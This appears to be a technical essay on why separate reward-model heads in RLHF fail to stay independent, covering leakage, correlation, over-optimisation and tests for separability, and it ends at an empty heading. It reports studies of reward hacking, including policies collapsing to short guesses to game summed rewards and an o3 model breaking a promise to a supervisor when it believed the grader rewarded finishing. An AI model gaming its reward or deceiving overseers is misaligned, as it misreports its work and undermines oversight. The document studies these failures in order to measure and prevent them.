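Suppose a developer has separate heads for citation quality and brevity, both of which pass every test on ordinary answers, and trains a policy on a weighted sum of their scores. Citation quality can still be tied to length in three ways. First, the citation score may depend slightly on length, and the policy will exploit that dependence. Second, the policy's well-cited answers may tend to be its longer ones, so rewarding citations favours length even if the citation score doesn't depend on it. Third, the policy may start to write answers unlike any in the training pairs, and the pairs don't constrain the scores of such answers.

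### Leakage and correlation in numbers

An invented example shows how much leakage and correlation each contribute. The citation quality and length of the reference policy's answers are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance matrix Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The reward R is a sum of the two attributes, weighted by w.

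For a bell curve, reweighting answers by e^(R/β), as the best policy under a KL penalty does, moves the averages without changing the spread:

shift in the averages = Σw/β, at a KL divergence of wᵀΣw/(2β²).

A clean citation head has w = (1, 0). Optimising a policy against it with β = 0.5 raises citation quality by 2 standard deviations and length by 1, at a KL divergence of 2 nats (natural-log units). Best-of-n selection reaches the same divergence when n is about 19. Length rises even though the head gives it no weight, because the answers with the best citations are longer than average.

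The leaky head from the earlier two-feature example has w = (1, 0.6). The table compares it with the clean head at a divergence of 2 nats, with and without the correlation.

| Citation head | Correlation between attributes | Shift in citation quality | Shift in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Leaky | 0 | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaky | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.57 |

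A correlation of 0.5 increases answer length about as much as a leak of 0.6 does. This matters only if the developer doesn't want longer answers. The developer would probably welcome a similar increase in relevance.

In this example, more pressure moves both attributes further but keeps the ratio between them the same. A small leak can have a much larger relative effect when the unwanted attribute varies more. Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 units for length and 1 for citation quality. A leak of 0.1 per unit of length then lengthens answers by 0.9 units for every unit of improvement in citation quality, because the shift depends on the variance of length, which is 9. If the policy runs out of better sources to cite, any further reward has to come from length.

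The same principle holds without bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the best policy changes the average of any bounded attribute g by

Cov(g, e^(R/β)) / average of e^(R/β),

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's answers to a prompt. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Under weak pressure, this is roughly Cov(g, R)/β. For the leaky head with correlated attributes, the covariance between length and reward is 1.1, of which 0.5 comes from the correlation and 0.6 from the leak. The policy responds only to the total, so a developer who sees answers getting longer can't tell from that alone whether the score leaks.

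Shapira and colleagues tested the principle on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Increasing n in best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

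### Traits that rise without a reward

A reward model's preference for agreement could come from leakage or from correlation. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) ruled out leakage by using a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and varied how often the hint was right across training runs. They then gave each model questions with wrong hints and measured how much changing the hint changed the answer.

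When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time in training, they had almost no effect on the final models. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance. When hints were right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. A model trained without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of questions correctly.

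Soubki and colleagues explain the change with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. For one training step,

change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The equation requires only that s stay the same for a given answer. Added up over training, it predicted the change in hint-following to within 0.016, averaged across runs.

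The equation can't predict what training will do, because ω is known only after each step. Runs with the same hint accuracy also ended very differently, so a trait that correlates with the reward may hitchhike, but won't always. For a reward model with several heads, the experiment suggests that training on even a perfect correctness score can change how much a policy defers to its users. Matched pairs can't prevent this, because they determine how the score responds to an edit, not which attributes occur together in the policy's answers.

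### Answers unlike the training pairs

The bell-curve example can't explain why, in practice, quality often rises and then falls under optimisation. In that example, each average moves in a straight line as 1/β grows. If the true value of an answer is also a weighted sum of its attributes, it either rises throughout training or falls throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models, known as proxies. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked them with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with a and b as fitted constants that differ between the two methods,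 the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d);

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall while the proxy's score keeps rising. If the formulas still hold that far past the peak, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results.

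Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise can't produce such a peak. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. Something else must change as the policy moves. An attribute may help only up to a point, as length often does, or the policy may reach answers where the proxy is wrong in a new way.

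The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained directly on preferences, as in DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

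In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly but the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

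The citation score failed in the same way. It passed its tests on short answers but rewarded repeated references in 900-word answers. Tie pairs make a score reliable over a wider range of answers, but only as wide as the range the pairs cover.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what optimisation achieves. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

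gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures distance from the base policy, as KL does, but grows much faster when a policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gave. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With the same gain and χ² = 4, the limit is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

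The limit is strict. In the bell-curve example, a KL divergence of 2 nats corresponds to a χ² of about 54, so the clean head's proxy gain of 2 guarantees an improvement only if the proxy's correlation with the true reward exceeds 0.96. Few learned scores are likely to be that accurate, so the theorem is more useful for identifying dangerous kinds of drift than for setting a safe amount.

### Valid criteria with a harmful sum

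Two papers from autumn 2026 report failures that can occur even when no single score is flawed. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward that combines several scores hackable if every policy that maximises it is worse, by the true reward, than some policy with a lower combined reward.

Their theoretical model has a hard primary goal, such as a correct answer, and an easy auxiliary one, such as a short answer. The policy can aim for either. Aiming for brevity always produces a short answer, and the answer is correct with probability η. Aiming for correctness produces a correct answer with probability η + (1 − η)ρ and a short one with probability η. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the expected rewards are as follows.

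| What the policy aims for | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a short answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The policy that is wrong 90% of the time has the higher summed score. Li and colleagues prove that in this case an averaged version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, always ends up optimising for brevity, whatever the starting policy. The result holds for any rule that treats the two scores alike and rewards success on just one of them.

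Choosing better weights doesn't reliably solve the problem. A lower weight on brevity would stop the sum in the table from favouring it, but GRPO can cancel the change. The algorithm generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that none of eight answers to a hard question is correct and only one is short. The short answer gets an adjusted reward of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1, because the division cancels the weight. On hard questions like this, the policy therefore learns to be brief just as strongly as it did before the weight was lowered.

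Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics with several language models. They gave one auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens, which is a reasonable goal, and another for negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grader. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Accuracy, brevity rewarded | Average tokens | Accuracy, negative answers rewarded | Negative answers |
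|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Each score standardised before adding | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |

With equal weights, the policy stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. Unequal weights prevented this collapse for negative answers in this model, but not for brevity. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, they prevented neither collapse. Whether the brevity result counts as hacking depends on the definition. Its accuracy was a third of what rewarding correctness alone achieved, but still higher than before training. By Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, with correctness as the true reward, only the collapse to negative answers is therefore hacking.

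In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed the collapse during training. They rewarded a version of Qwen3-4B equally for accuracy, format and length control on mathematics problems. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A wrong answer in the right format and of the right length earns 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on both earns 1. Once most answers in a group are wrong but meet the format and length criteria, the policy has few correct ones to learn from, which makes recovery difficult.

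Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on correctness and citation quality, much as in the running example. They used two sets of questions that call for long answers and scored both criteria automatically. Each table cell gives the correctness score, then the citation score, both out of 100. The last column shows results for their own method, which keeps changing the weights during training.

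| Model and questions | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |

On ELI5, equal weights improved citations but lowered correctness in both models. On ASQA, both scores rose, so these criteria don't always conflict, even in the same models. The adaptive weights did better in every row, but a rise in correctness from 21.7 to 65.3 is so large that the policy may have learned what the automated score rewards as well as how to answer the questions.

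In the mathematics experiments, a program checks each criterion, and length can't affect whether it accepts an answer as correct. The scores are therefore about as well separated as they can be. Even perfect separation would not have prevented these collapses, because they come from how the training reward combines the scores and from how much easier one score is to earn. The reward models in fine-grained RLHF also competed, but more mildly.

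### Pleasing the grader as a shared cause

Scores can also rise together because the policy has learned to infer what its grader rewards. Such a policy might add sources when the grader checks citations, repeat the user's wording when it checks relevance, and cut words when it checks brevity. All three scores would rise, but editing one attribute at a time would reveal no leakage between the heads, because the correlation comes from the policy.

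Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reinforcement learning can produce policies like this. They define reward-seeking as how much a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the preferences. If each copy follows the grader, the model is reward-seeking.

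The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
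|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as quotation marks. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve a grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed the grader more strongly after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

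These experiments didn't use a reward model with several heads, so they don't show that grader-pleasing raises separate criteria together. The late version of o3 was more honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded and less honest when it thought finishing the task would be. This suggests that a grader-pleasing policy would raise the criteria it believes the grader scores, but could sacrifice any that the grader doesn't score, such as clarity in the earlier example. A joint rise isn't proof of grader-pleasing either, because a policy that simply became better at answering questions would also improve on several criteria at once.

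*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough diversity, reward-seeking can become dominant in the model even if it is very rare at the start. The model doesn't test the effect of adding criteria, but if its result carries over to real training, more criteria could make a policy more likely to adopt one strategy for all of them.

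### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest defence is to keep the policy close to its starting point. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on it, while a policy trained without any limit scored 9.16. With the best setting of a KL penalty, the trained policy scored 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty it scored 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, though results with the chi-squared penalty varied less.

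A KL limit restrains leakage, correlation and drift into unfamiliar answers, but it restrains wanted changes too. In the bell-curve example, the clean head adds one unit of length for every two units of citation quality at any value of β. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty.

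How much drift a developer can afford depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K, trained on M comparisons, can't gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. KL beyond the logarithm can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 12.2 for 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only 27%. With p = 0.01, the same datasets justify budgets of about 3.0 and 7.6 nats.

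Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a small proxy could reach followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiments support slow growth with data more than this exact formula. The theory also gives each answer a single gold reward, so it can't help a developer divide comparisons among several criteria.

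### Updating the reward model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the answers the reward models had learned from. A developer can instead pause training, collect the policy's latest answers and make new pairs from them. A new tie pair could match one of the 900-word answers with a copy that cites each reference only once. A new matched pair could contain a long answer and a copy in which an irrelevant source replaces a supporting one. Retraining on these pairs should make the citation score reliable again on the kind of answer the policy now writes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, the current policy has become the new base policy, and the developer has restored the correlation on its answers.

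This is the most direct remedy for unfamiliar answers, but it has to continue while the policy keeps changing. It also requires labels for increasingly strange text, which judges may find harder to rate. It doesn't separate attributes that occur together in good answers, so even a perfectly retrained score would still be higher for the longer ones. It may not stop grader-pleasing either. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding training examples can fail against reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's judgements gets the same high reward as one that does what the developer intended.

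### Constraining criteria separately

A developer who doesn't want longer answers can add a term to the reward that holds average length steady. In the bell-curve example, the total weights on citation quality and length must be (1, −0.5), which makes the reward uncorrelated with length under the reference policy. At 2 nats, citation quality then rises by 1.73 instead of 2, and average length doesn't change. The required length penalty is 0.5 with a clean citation head and 1.1 with the leaky one, and the resulting policy is identical.

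Making a citation score uncorrelated with length penalises padding and stops a policy's answers from getting longer on average. A developer can get the same effect by having the citation score measure only citations and putting the length penalty in a separate brevity score. The developer can then still see what each score measures.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for attributes that are either present or absent. Among all policies that don't make the attribute more common, the one closest to the ordinary optimum comes from subtracting a penalty of

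λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of answers that have the attribute, if this is positive. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(R/β) among the reference policy's answers with and without the attribute. If m₁ is twice m₀ and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. They did not train a policy with this correction, and they warn that a policy could learn to fool whatever detects the attribute. This is less of a worry for length, which a program can count, than for relevance or sycophancy. A constraint can also push the policy towards something else, as when the length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* made answers more confident and less accurate.

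The form of the constraint matters too. When Li and colleagues adapted a published method that adjusts the weights to meet constraints, the policy collapsed to 9-token guesses, just as it had with equal weights. Their own method, trust-anchored gating, rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. With their settings, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B reached 58.1% accuracy with answers averaging 175 tokens, compared with 63.4% and 310 tokens when trained for correctness alone.

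To choose which score should act as the gate, Li and colleagues briefly train a policy on each score alone and pick the score that moves the policy least, on the theory that shortcuts cause large shifts. In every experiment, that score was correctness. Yuan and colleagues use adaptive weights, increasing the weight of any score that is low, unstable or no longer improving, which doesn't require a main criterion. On mathematics, average accuracy with these weights was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights and 55.9% before training. The score for correct format was 70.2, compared with 94.4 for equal weights, which is a reasonable trade-off if accuracy matters more.

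Gating works best when one criterion clearly takes priority over another. A developer could withhold credit for brevity until an answer is well cited, but would also have to decide whether a well-cited answer to the wrong question should get any credit.

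## How to test whether criteria are separate

Testing a citation head on held-out matched pairs can't show whether length leaks into its score, because the effect of length cancels in these pairs just as it did in the matched pairs used for training. The head could pick the better-cited answer in 97% of the held-out pairs even if length affects its score.

Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is also a weak guide. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares reward models with and without an extra stage of pre-training. The models without it were competitive on preference tests, but policies trained on their scores did substantially worse. To find leakage, a developer has to vary the attributes that shouldn't matter and see which scores change.

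### The leakage table

The basic test is to change the same attribute in each of a set of ordinary answers and record how far every score moves. Repeating this for each attribute produces a table. The numbers below are invented. Each is the average change in a score, measured in standard deviations of that score across ordinary answers.

| What changes | Citation score | Relevance score | Brevity score |
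|---|---|---|---|
| Citations get better | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Relevance gets better | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| The answer gets shorter | −0.40 | 0.04 | 1.10 |

The diagonal entries should be large, and every other entry measures leakage. A column tests consistency, which means a score barely changes when only other criteria change. A row tests restrictiveness, which means changing one criterion barely affects the other scores. The brevity score is consistent, because improving citations or relevance barely changes it. But brevity isn't restrictive, since shortening an answer lowers its citation score by 0.40. The fault is in the citation head, which rewards length. Improving only the citations raises the relevance score by 0.35, perhaps because of a halo effect in the labels. Improving only relevance changes the citation score by just 0.05. Because leakage can differ by direction, a developer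 needs all nine entries. Extra rows for attributes without a score, such as tone, would reveal leakage from those too.

Averages can hide leakage. If padding raises the citation score by 0.5 in half the answers and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest, the average change is zero. Squaring the changes before averaging avoids this, and Shu and colleagues do so in their normalised consistency score. For a citation score r, with q as citation quality and z as everything else about an answer, it is

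1 − (average of [r(q, z) − r(q, z′)]²) / (average of [r(q, z) − r(q′, z′)]²).

The numerator compares two random answers with the same citation quality, and the denominator compares any two random answers. The result is 1 if only citation quality affects the score, and 0 if answers with equally good citations get scores as far apart as two random answers do.

For example, let r = q + 0.6l, where q and length l are independent and each has a variance of 1. The consistency score is 1 − 0.72/2.72 = 0.74. Reducing the leak from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the score to 0.99. If the standard deviation of length is then 3, the score is 0.92. The leak can matter even when the score is this high. In the earlier example, a leak of this size added 0.9 units of length for every unit of improvement in citations.

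Unlike a correlation test, this measure gives a clean head a perfect score even when good citations and length tend to occur together. A developer can estimate the numerator from held-out tie pairs if those pairs vary every other attribute. A low score doesn't identify which attribute is leaking, so the table is still useful for finding it.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes a real table of this kind for language models that act as judges. GPT-4 made 18 types of edit to 1,000 short texts, each edit meant to damage one quality. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the edited versions on 11 criteria. The table gives the average drop in score, on a five-point scale, for four of the edit types and four of the criteria.

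| Edit | Coherence | Grammar | Simplicity | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes added | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Unusual words substituted | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Facts contradicted | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, although the grammar was still correct. The top row has almost no leakage, but only because the swapped sentences barely changed any of GPT-3.5's scores. A small off-diagonal entry is therefore evidence that the criteria are separate only if the diagonal entry in the same row is large.

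GPT-4 responded more strongly to the edits that should have affected its judgments, but also to those that should not have. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably. Both models are now old, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more recent test in which the criterion also had too little effect on verdicts. The test kept each answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. Some of these failures may be due to errors in the reversed criteria, which were written by a small model, Mistral-7B. The test also can't be used on a trained head, because it doesn't read a written criterion.

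### Correcting for imperfect edits

The leakage table depends on changing one attribute at a time, and language models tend to change other things when they rewrite. The method in Reber and colleagues' paper, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), corrects for some of these side effects by comparing two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. To measure the effect of length on a score:

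1. Take a short answer and have a language model make it longer, changing nothing else.
2. Have the model make the result short again, changing nothing else.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
4. Do the same with answers that start out long, shortening them first and then lengthening them.
5. Average the differences.

One of their examples is a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.134, GPT-4o's longer rewrite 0.174, and its shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length added 0.040, but comparing the two rewrites suggests it added only about 0.01. Most of the apparent effect of length came from other improvements GPT-4o made in the first rewrite and kept when it shortened the text.

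If a reward model has several heads, a developer can use the same two rewrites to fill a whole row of the leakage table. The developer should also keep separate averages for answers that started short and answers that started long, because Reber and colleagues found that the effect of adding an attribute can differ substantially from the effect of removing it.

The researchers validated RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect a reward model's score. One review with typos scored −7.6, and rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. Rewriting it to start with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. The more typos the researchers added, the more an initial vowel seemed to lower the score when they used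 a single rewrite, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made positive reviews increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, comparing long reviews with short ones made length seem to matter increasingly. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted, while RATE's stayed constant. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have depended on how often helpful answers in the data were also complex. RATE's estimate again stayed nearly constant.

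Reber and colleagues then compared two public reward models. The company NCSOFT had designed one of them to correct several biases in the other, including a preference for length. RATE showed a smaller reduction in length bias than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, and it indicated that the newer model may have started to penalise complexity. Across the reward models they tested, RATE also gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models could come from how people have measured it.

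### Errors that remain after rewriting twice

One of RATE's two assumptions is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is making a text longer or shorter, so that side effect cancels. But suppose it adds 20 words whenever it improves the citations and removes 20 whenever it makes them worse. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as citations. The brevity score will change even if the brevity head is perfect, and the table will show leakage that doesn't exist. Counting the words in both rewrites would catch this, but a similar change in tone would be harder to spot.

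RATE also assumes that the side effects of rewriting add to the score without interacting with anything else. This is especially doubtful for a policy's unusual outputs. For example, length might raise the citation score only in answers that repeat their references. If the rewriting model removes the repetition, neither rewrite will show the effect, and RATE will miss the leakage. For such answers, a program that deletes or inserts exact pieces of text is safer than a model that rewrites the whole answer.

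Some attributes also have no clear meaning for certain texts. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Rewriting twice can't fix an edit like that, so people still need to read a sample of the rewrites.

### Answers on which criteria conflict

When one answer is better than another on every criterion, a judge with only an overall impression will get every verdict right. A harder test uses pairs in which, for example, one answer has better citations and the other is more relevant.

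Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, built a benchmark for this from answers to questions about images. People compared 425 pairs of answers on several criteria, and in 315 of those pairs at least two criteria favoured different answers. The benchmark's conflict matching rate is

(conflicting pairs of criteria with both verdicts right) / (all conflicting pairs of criteria).

A judge that always prefers the same answer on both criteria scores 0, even though half its verdicts on conflicting criteria are right. If a judge's errors on different criteria were independent, its score would be roughly the square of its accuracy. The third column below gives that square, which is only a rough guide because the accuracy figures average over criteria and include verdicts that didn't conflict.

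| Judge and task | Average accuracy | Accuracy squared | Conflict matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended answers | 69.6% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-ended answers | 54.4% | 29.6% | 17.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B, open-ended answers | 55.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% |

The first two judges did about as well on conflicts as their accuracy would predict, but UnifiedReward did far worse. It is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on overall judgements, and that training slightly raised its accuracy but halved its conflict matching rate. The rate rose to 20.4% for R1-Reward, another judge based on the same model, so this kind of training doesn't always make conflicts harder to judge.

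A developer can run the same test on separate heads by checking which answer each head scores higher. Pairs in which each answer is better on a different criterion may become rare once a policy has learned to raise every score together. The developer can then create such pairs by editing a policy's answer, for instance by giving it a better source and adding an irrelevant paragraph.

### Repeating the test as a policy trains

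A developer can test separability by saving the policy at several distances from its starting point, such as 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats of KL divergence, and building a new table from its answers at each one. The prompts, edits and reward model should stay the same, as should the standard deviations used to scale the scores. If the standard deviations were recalculated each time, a change in how much the scores vary could look like a change in leakage.

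In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) made measurements of this kind with single-score reward models. They used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality, and called any reward that these didn't support "rent". At several points in training, they used a program to delete one behaviour from the policy's answers without changing the rest of the text. In one combination of policy and reward model, formatting accounted for −20% of the growth in rent at step 100 and 35% at step 600. A test on the starting policy's answers would have missed this, because formatting carried no rent there, even with best-of-256 selection. The increase doesn't prove that the reward model's response to formatting changed, since the answers may have contained more formatting.

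In another test, the policies answered questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. A Llama reward model initially gave a Qwen policy's invented details the same average score as honest uncertainty. After the policy trained on the reward model's scores, the reward model rated invented details 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations lower. This comparison used different answers rather than edited versions of the same answer, so other differences between the answers may have contributed.

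A follow-up from the same group, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a repeated leakage table. The researchers retrained copies of a reward model to value particular features more or less than a control copy did. They then deleted features from answers and recorded how far each copy's score fell. The table gives the results, in standard deviations relative to the control, for one copy meant to value headers and lists of resources more, and list markers and closing summaries less.

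| Answers tested | Headers and bold | List markers | Closing summary | List of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.83 | −0.94 | −0.48 | 0.37 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.74 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

Both rows use the same reward model on different answers. A developer who tested it on the earlier answers would have greatly overestimated three of the four changes. The policies had trained on the original reward model, not this copy, so the difference comes from the new kind of answer rather than from a policy exploiting weaknesses particular to the copy.

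The copies also showed leakage between preferences. The training data included pairs meant to keep the value of ordinary content fixed, but the penalty for deleting a random sentence still changed by −0.06 to 0.45, depending on the copy.

The tests behind a leakage table should include some double edits, because changing one attribute at a time would miss interactions between attributes. In the original reward model, deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.485.

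The deletion effects also only partly predicted what policies learned. Wang and colleagues used them to predict how much formatting and length would change when a policy switched to an altered reward model, and these predictions explained 50% of the change. Predictions based on the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, across 16 answers to each prompt, explained 82%. For length alone, the figures were 7% and 84%. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a developer who wants to predict what a policy will do needs the covariance as well as the leakage table.

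That covariance can change during training. In one experiment, the researchers lowered a reward model's preference for formatting and trained policies with that reward model for 400 steps. With a strong KL penalty, the new incentive to remove formatting roughly doubled. With a weaker penalty, the incentive reversed, so the altered reward model encouraged formatting more than the control did. They don't know why. All these experiments used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

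### Which results would count

The table sets out how a developer could interpret the measurements.

| Measurement | Merely apparent separability | Genuine separability |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scores on ordinary answers | Near zero | Any value |
| Leakage on ordinary answers | Small or large | Small, with a strong response to each score's own criterion |
| Leakage on a trained policy's answers | Grows with KL divergence | Stays small |
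| Response to the head's own criterion on those answers | May weaken | Stays strong |
| Verdicts on conflicting answers | Heads often prefer the same answer | Each head follows its own criterion |

Suppose that making an answer longer changes its citation score by 0.03 standard deviations before optimisation, 0.06 at 5 nats and 0.70 at 20 nats, while the effect of better citations falls from 1.20 to 0.50. The score was separable on ordinary answers but not under optimisation. If the effects instead stay near 0.03 and 1.20 throughout, the evidence for separability is much stronger, though only for the attributes and the amount of optimisation tested.

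A developer needs to define "small" before the test begins. Wang and colleagues counted an intended change as real only if it was at least three times the typical movement of features they hadn't tried to change. For a leakage table, the developer could paraphrase answers without altering any criterion and use the resulting change in scores as the noise level.

If all the scores rise together during training but the leakage tables still show no leakage, the scores are rising together because of the policy, not the heads.

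### What researchers have not measured

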